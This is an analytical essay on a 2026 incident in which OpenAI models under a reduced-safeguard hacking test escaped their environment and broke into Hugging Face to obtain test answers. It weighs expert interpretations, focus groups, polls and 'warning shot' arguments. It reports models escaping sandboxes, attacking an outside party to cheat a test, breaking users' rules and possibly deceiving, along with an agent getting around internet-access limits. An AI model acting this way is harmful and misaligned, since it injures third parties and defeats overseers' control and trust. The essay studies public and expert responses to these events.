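On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model the agent used. On 21 July OpenAI attributed the breach to two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

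Five days is quick even by WWA's standards, but OpenAI could check its own records. Unlike WWA, it was reporting on itself, so it had a stake in the result. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details because OpenAI's first account was only a basic overview.

Nobody appears to have counted news stories before and after 21 July, so the effect of the attribution on coverage is uncertain. The attribution did make national news. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes headlines from CNBC and ABC7 that name OpenAI. The conservative Washington Examiner covered it the next day in Rowe's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (2026), which noted that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common. The left-leaning Common Dreams also covered it that summer. On 2 August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last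 month's hack* (2026) still described a model that "went rogue".

Galtung and Ruge would have expected naming a famous company to make the story more newsworthy. A count of articles could not isolate that effect, however, because OpenAI also revealed that no human attacker was involved and that a safety test had gone wrong. Hugging Face had blamed an AI agent from the start, and OpenAI's later announcement told people whose AI it was. In climate attribution, by contrast, the news is usually the link to the hazard itself.

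### A dangerous model or a badly secured test

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the incident a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. She wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it and still do not know how to prevent it. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the main issue was OpenAI's recklessness in removing safeguards, isolating the models poorly and not watching them closely enough. A week after the attribution, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

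Both explanations can be right. The intrusion would not have happened without such capable models, and it probably would not have happened if the test environment had been secure. The models' capability and the insecure environment were each a necessary cause in Hannart's sense, with a probability of necessity close to 1. Neither was sufficient alone, so it makes little sense to argue about which was the "real" cause.

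People disagree more usefully about what the models' behaviour showed. In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the models never abandoned the goal OpenAI set them, but pursued it in a way nobody had expected. He saw no sign that they had tried to mislead anyone. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, told Nolan that newer models break their users' rules more often. A model that cheats to pass a test is worrying, but less so than one that hides a different goal from its developers.

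The dispute resembles one over whether climate change or poor planning caused a flood. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that saying the model "went rogue" let OpenAI blame the model instead of its own experiment, much as a negligent mayor might blame emissions for a flood. But unlike the mayor, who did not cause global warming, OpenAI both built the models and ran the test, so it is responsible under either explanation.

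Lawfare applies the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to the affair, meaning criticism that also advertises how powerful a product is. It suggests that OpenAI turned a real crisis to its advantage, not that the company staged the breach. If so, the public has reason to discount OpenAI's tone, but not the intrusion, which the victim confirmed. Platformer asked OpenAI whether the unreleased model had reached the level at which the company's own policy requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The answer could settle part of the argument, but OpenAI did not reply.

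### What happened in the focus groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, is the closest thing to a test of the incident's effect on opinion. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

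The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

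The result is plausible because conservatives who distrust the executives of AI companies have little reason to accept their warnings, but can believe that an intrusion happened without trusting them if the victim confirmed it. However, Engagious gives no group sizes and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, and any of those changes could have helped. It replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and it openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction.

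The script was also written to persuade. Engagious' outline of the story includes the model "engaging in deception", which Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen no sign of in July. The outline may be accurate, since more details emerged before the August groups. But an account that left out the deception or mentioned the reduced safeguards might have had less effect.

The incident had less effect on support for policy. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round already supported all six proposed measures, including government testing and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. The second script therefore had less room to change their policy views than their fears.

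Everyone in the August groups heard about the intrusion and its cause together, so the test could not separate the effect of attribution from the effect of an alarming story. An experiment could separate the two with three versions of the same article. The first would report a break-in with no known cause, the second would add that an unknown AI agent was responsible, and the third would identify OpenAI's models. Comparing the first two would show how much concern blaming AI adds, and comparing the last two would show how much naming the developer adds.

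### Polls before and after

Only one of the available polls asked Americans the same question both earlier in 2026 and after the incident. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The September release of the same title found 53%.

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A large increase in this worry is therefore unlikely. But the question is a poor measure of the incident's effect, because a break-in at a technology company barely affects most people's daily lives. Someone could become much more worried about autonomous AI and still give the same answer.

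Other pairs of polls from 2026 look comparable but are not. CBS News and the pollster YouGov surveyed Americans in May (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026)), and CBS News published another poll in September (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). On the speed of AI development, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) presents a February survey, and Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October on a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

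| Subject | Before the incident | After the incident | Why the figures do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (Quinnipiac) | 80% concerned about AI | 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Different dangers |
| Harm (CBS News) | Questions on jobs, government policy and companies' motives | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | No earlier figure for the September finding |
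| Speed (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% "too quickly" | 64% "too fast" | Pew counted "not sure" as an answer |

The figures for speed show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Opinion appears unchanged if we count the 16% of Pew's respondents who said they were not sure. Without them, the February figure is 75%, compared with about 65% in September, which suggests a fall of about ten points, but neither reading is reliable.

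Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, based on the same question in both years. However, Semafor was reporting these results by 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, so the incident had hardly any time to influence them. Quinnipiac's figure had already risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found a smaller change on a broader question, with 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier.

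Americans were therefore already turning against AI before the incident, and worry about jobs is one likely reason. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in Quinnipiac's 2025 poll to 70% in its 2026 poll.

A stable average can also hide opposite changes. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares late 2024 with August 2026. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The interval is too long to attribute either change to the July incident.

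Even if the September polls had shown a jump, several other events could have explained it:

- On 20 July OpenAI described another model that had escaped its test environment and posted on the website GitHub.
- Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September, and President Trump opposed one.
- Data centres became an issue in the midterm election campaigns.
- In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). That report appeared on the last day of AP-NORC's interviews, too late to affect most of them.

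Attention may be more useful to measure than belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Theories of focusing events predict that an incident will change the second figure more than the first. Repeating the poll in August could have tested this.

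### Jobs, children and extinction

An earlier test suggests that a single incident competes with more familiar worries. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Participants answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so a typical participant saw each message about three times.

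Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about human extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that warnings about extinction have no effect. Participants also said which messages would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. In separate focus groups, people who cared about their jobs rarely saw political action as the answer and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The subject people find most compelling may therefore not lead them to put the most pressure on governments.

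The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face incident. Engagious' results suggest that a real event can make a remote danger more concrete, which would fit the third explanation. But Engagious did not test the incident alone. Its script first covered jobs, harm to children and other current problems, then the incident and future catastrophes.

Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a different kind of attributed incident, suicides linked to chatbots. American internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported on these suicides, including the death of the teenager Adam Raine and the lawsuit that followed. Searches show curiosity more than concern, and the timing alone does not prove that the reports caused the increase. Still, one family's story seems to have attracted more interest in regulation than years of expert warnings.

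### Can anyone rely on warning shots?

People who worry about AI often call an incident like this a "warning shot", meaning a limited failure that alerts the world to a larger danger. Some expect such incidents to win support for regulation that argument alone has not won. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, disagrees. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that a disaster changes minds only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next.

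She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on an explanation or lost interest. This resembles the argument for rapid attribution, and it fits the finding that people quickly decide what caused American storms.

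The July incident went better than Elmore's scenario in one respect, since both companies agreed on the cause within a week. Otherwise it went roughly as she would have expected, as experts disagreed about what it meant and most of Engagious' participants had missed it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the incident was new and asks why it had an effect when others did not. In April, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment after researchers told it to try. A likely reason for the difference is that the July incident had a victim outside the company running the test.

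The writer Gwern, whom a reader quotes beneath Elmore's essay, makes the deeper objection that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because a warning shot by definition does little harm, one person will see a narrow escape and another will see a minor fault that engineers can fix. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny. If companies keep fixing each fault and nothing terrible follows, the public may take the failures as evidence of safety.

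In a reply to Elmore's essay, Stefan Torges argues that she underestimates incidents. He points to research on "critical junctures", when a shock quickly changes policy that had long stayed much the same. His example is the launch of ChatGPT, though he admits that few of the resulting policies lasted. An incident can also lead politicians to discuss proposals they would have dismissed a week earlier, and it provides evidence for people who refuse to regulate a danger before it has appeared. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

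Torges also thinks that using such an opportunity takes a lot of preparation, so the two sides differ mainly on how much the event itself adds. Engagious' findings partly support each side. The incident reached conservatives whom the executives' warnings had not, but only after someone told them about it and explained why it mattered.

An incident may also draw attention to the wrong danger. A government could respond to the July break-in by improving cybersecurity but ignore how to control the models. The public may also have overlooked the problem of control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

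### How much one incident should change a person's mind

Greater concern after an incident matches the actual danger better if the incident was much more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. The example below applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to invented figures for three people.

| Claim and starting belief | Chance of such an incident if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
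|---|---|---|---|
| Models can escape tests when safeguards are reduced: 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| The same claim, from someone who expected it: 80% | 90% | 10% | 97% |
| Models on sale, with safeguards on, will attack outsiders: 20% | 50% | 30% | 29% |

The first person should become much more concerned. The second should change less because they mostly believed the claim already. This may be why some experts found the incident both unsurprising and alarming. The third should change least, because a test with reduced safeguards is weak evidence about products with their safeguards in place. A reader whose confidence in the third claim rises from 20% to 69% has overreacted, even though the incident was real and the attribution correct.

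People may also overreact by treating a memorable case as a common one. Trippenbach and colleagues call this the availability heuristic and recommend using vivid stories of harm "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories may be effective in a campaign, but they don't help the public judge how large a danger is. Reported driverless car crashes, for instance, nearly doubled in a year while the rate per mile fell.

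More attention could nonetheless bring some people's priorities into line with what they already believe. In Jain's poll, fewer than one in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely listed AI among their top two issues. Some may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders about AI, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If an incident leads such voters to give AI more weight, they are not necessarily overreacting, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

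OpenAI has not said how many similar tests ended without incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether such escapes happen in one test in ten or one in 10,000. The company told Fortune in July that it planned to publish a technical report. If the report includes that number, outsiders could estimate the rate.
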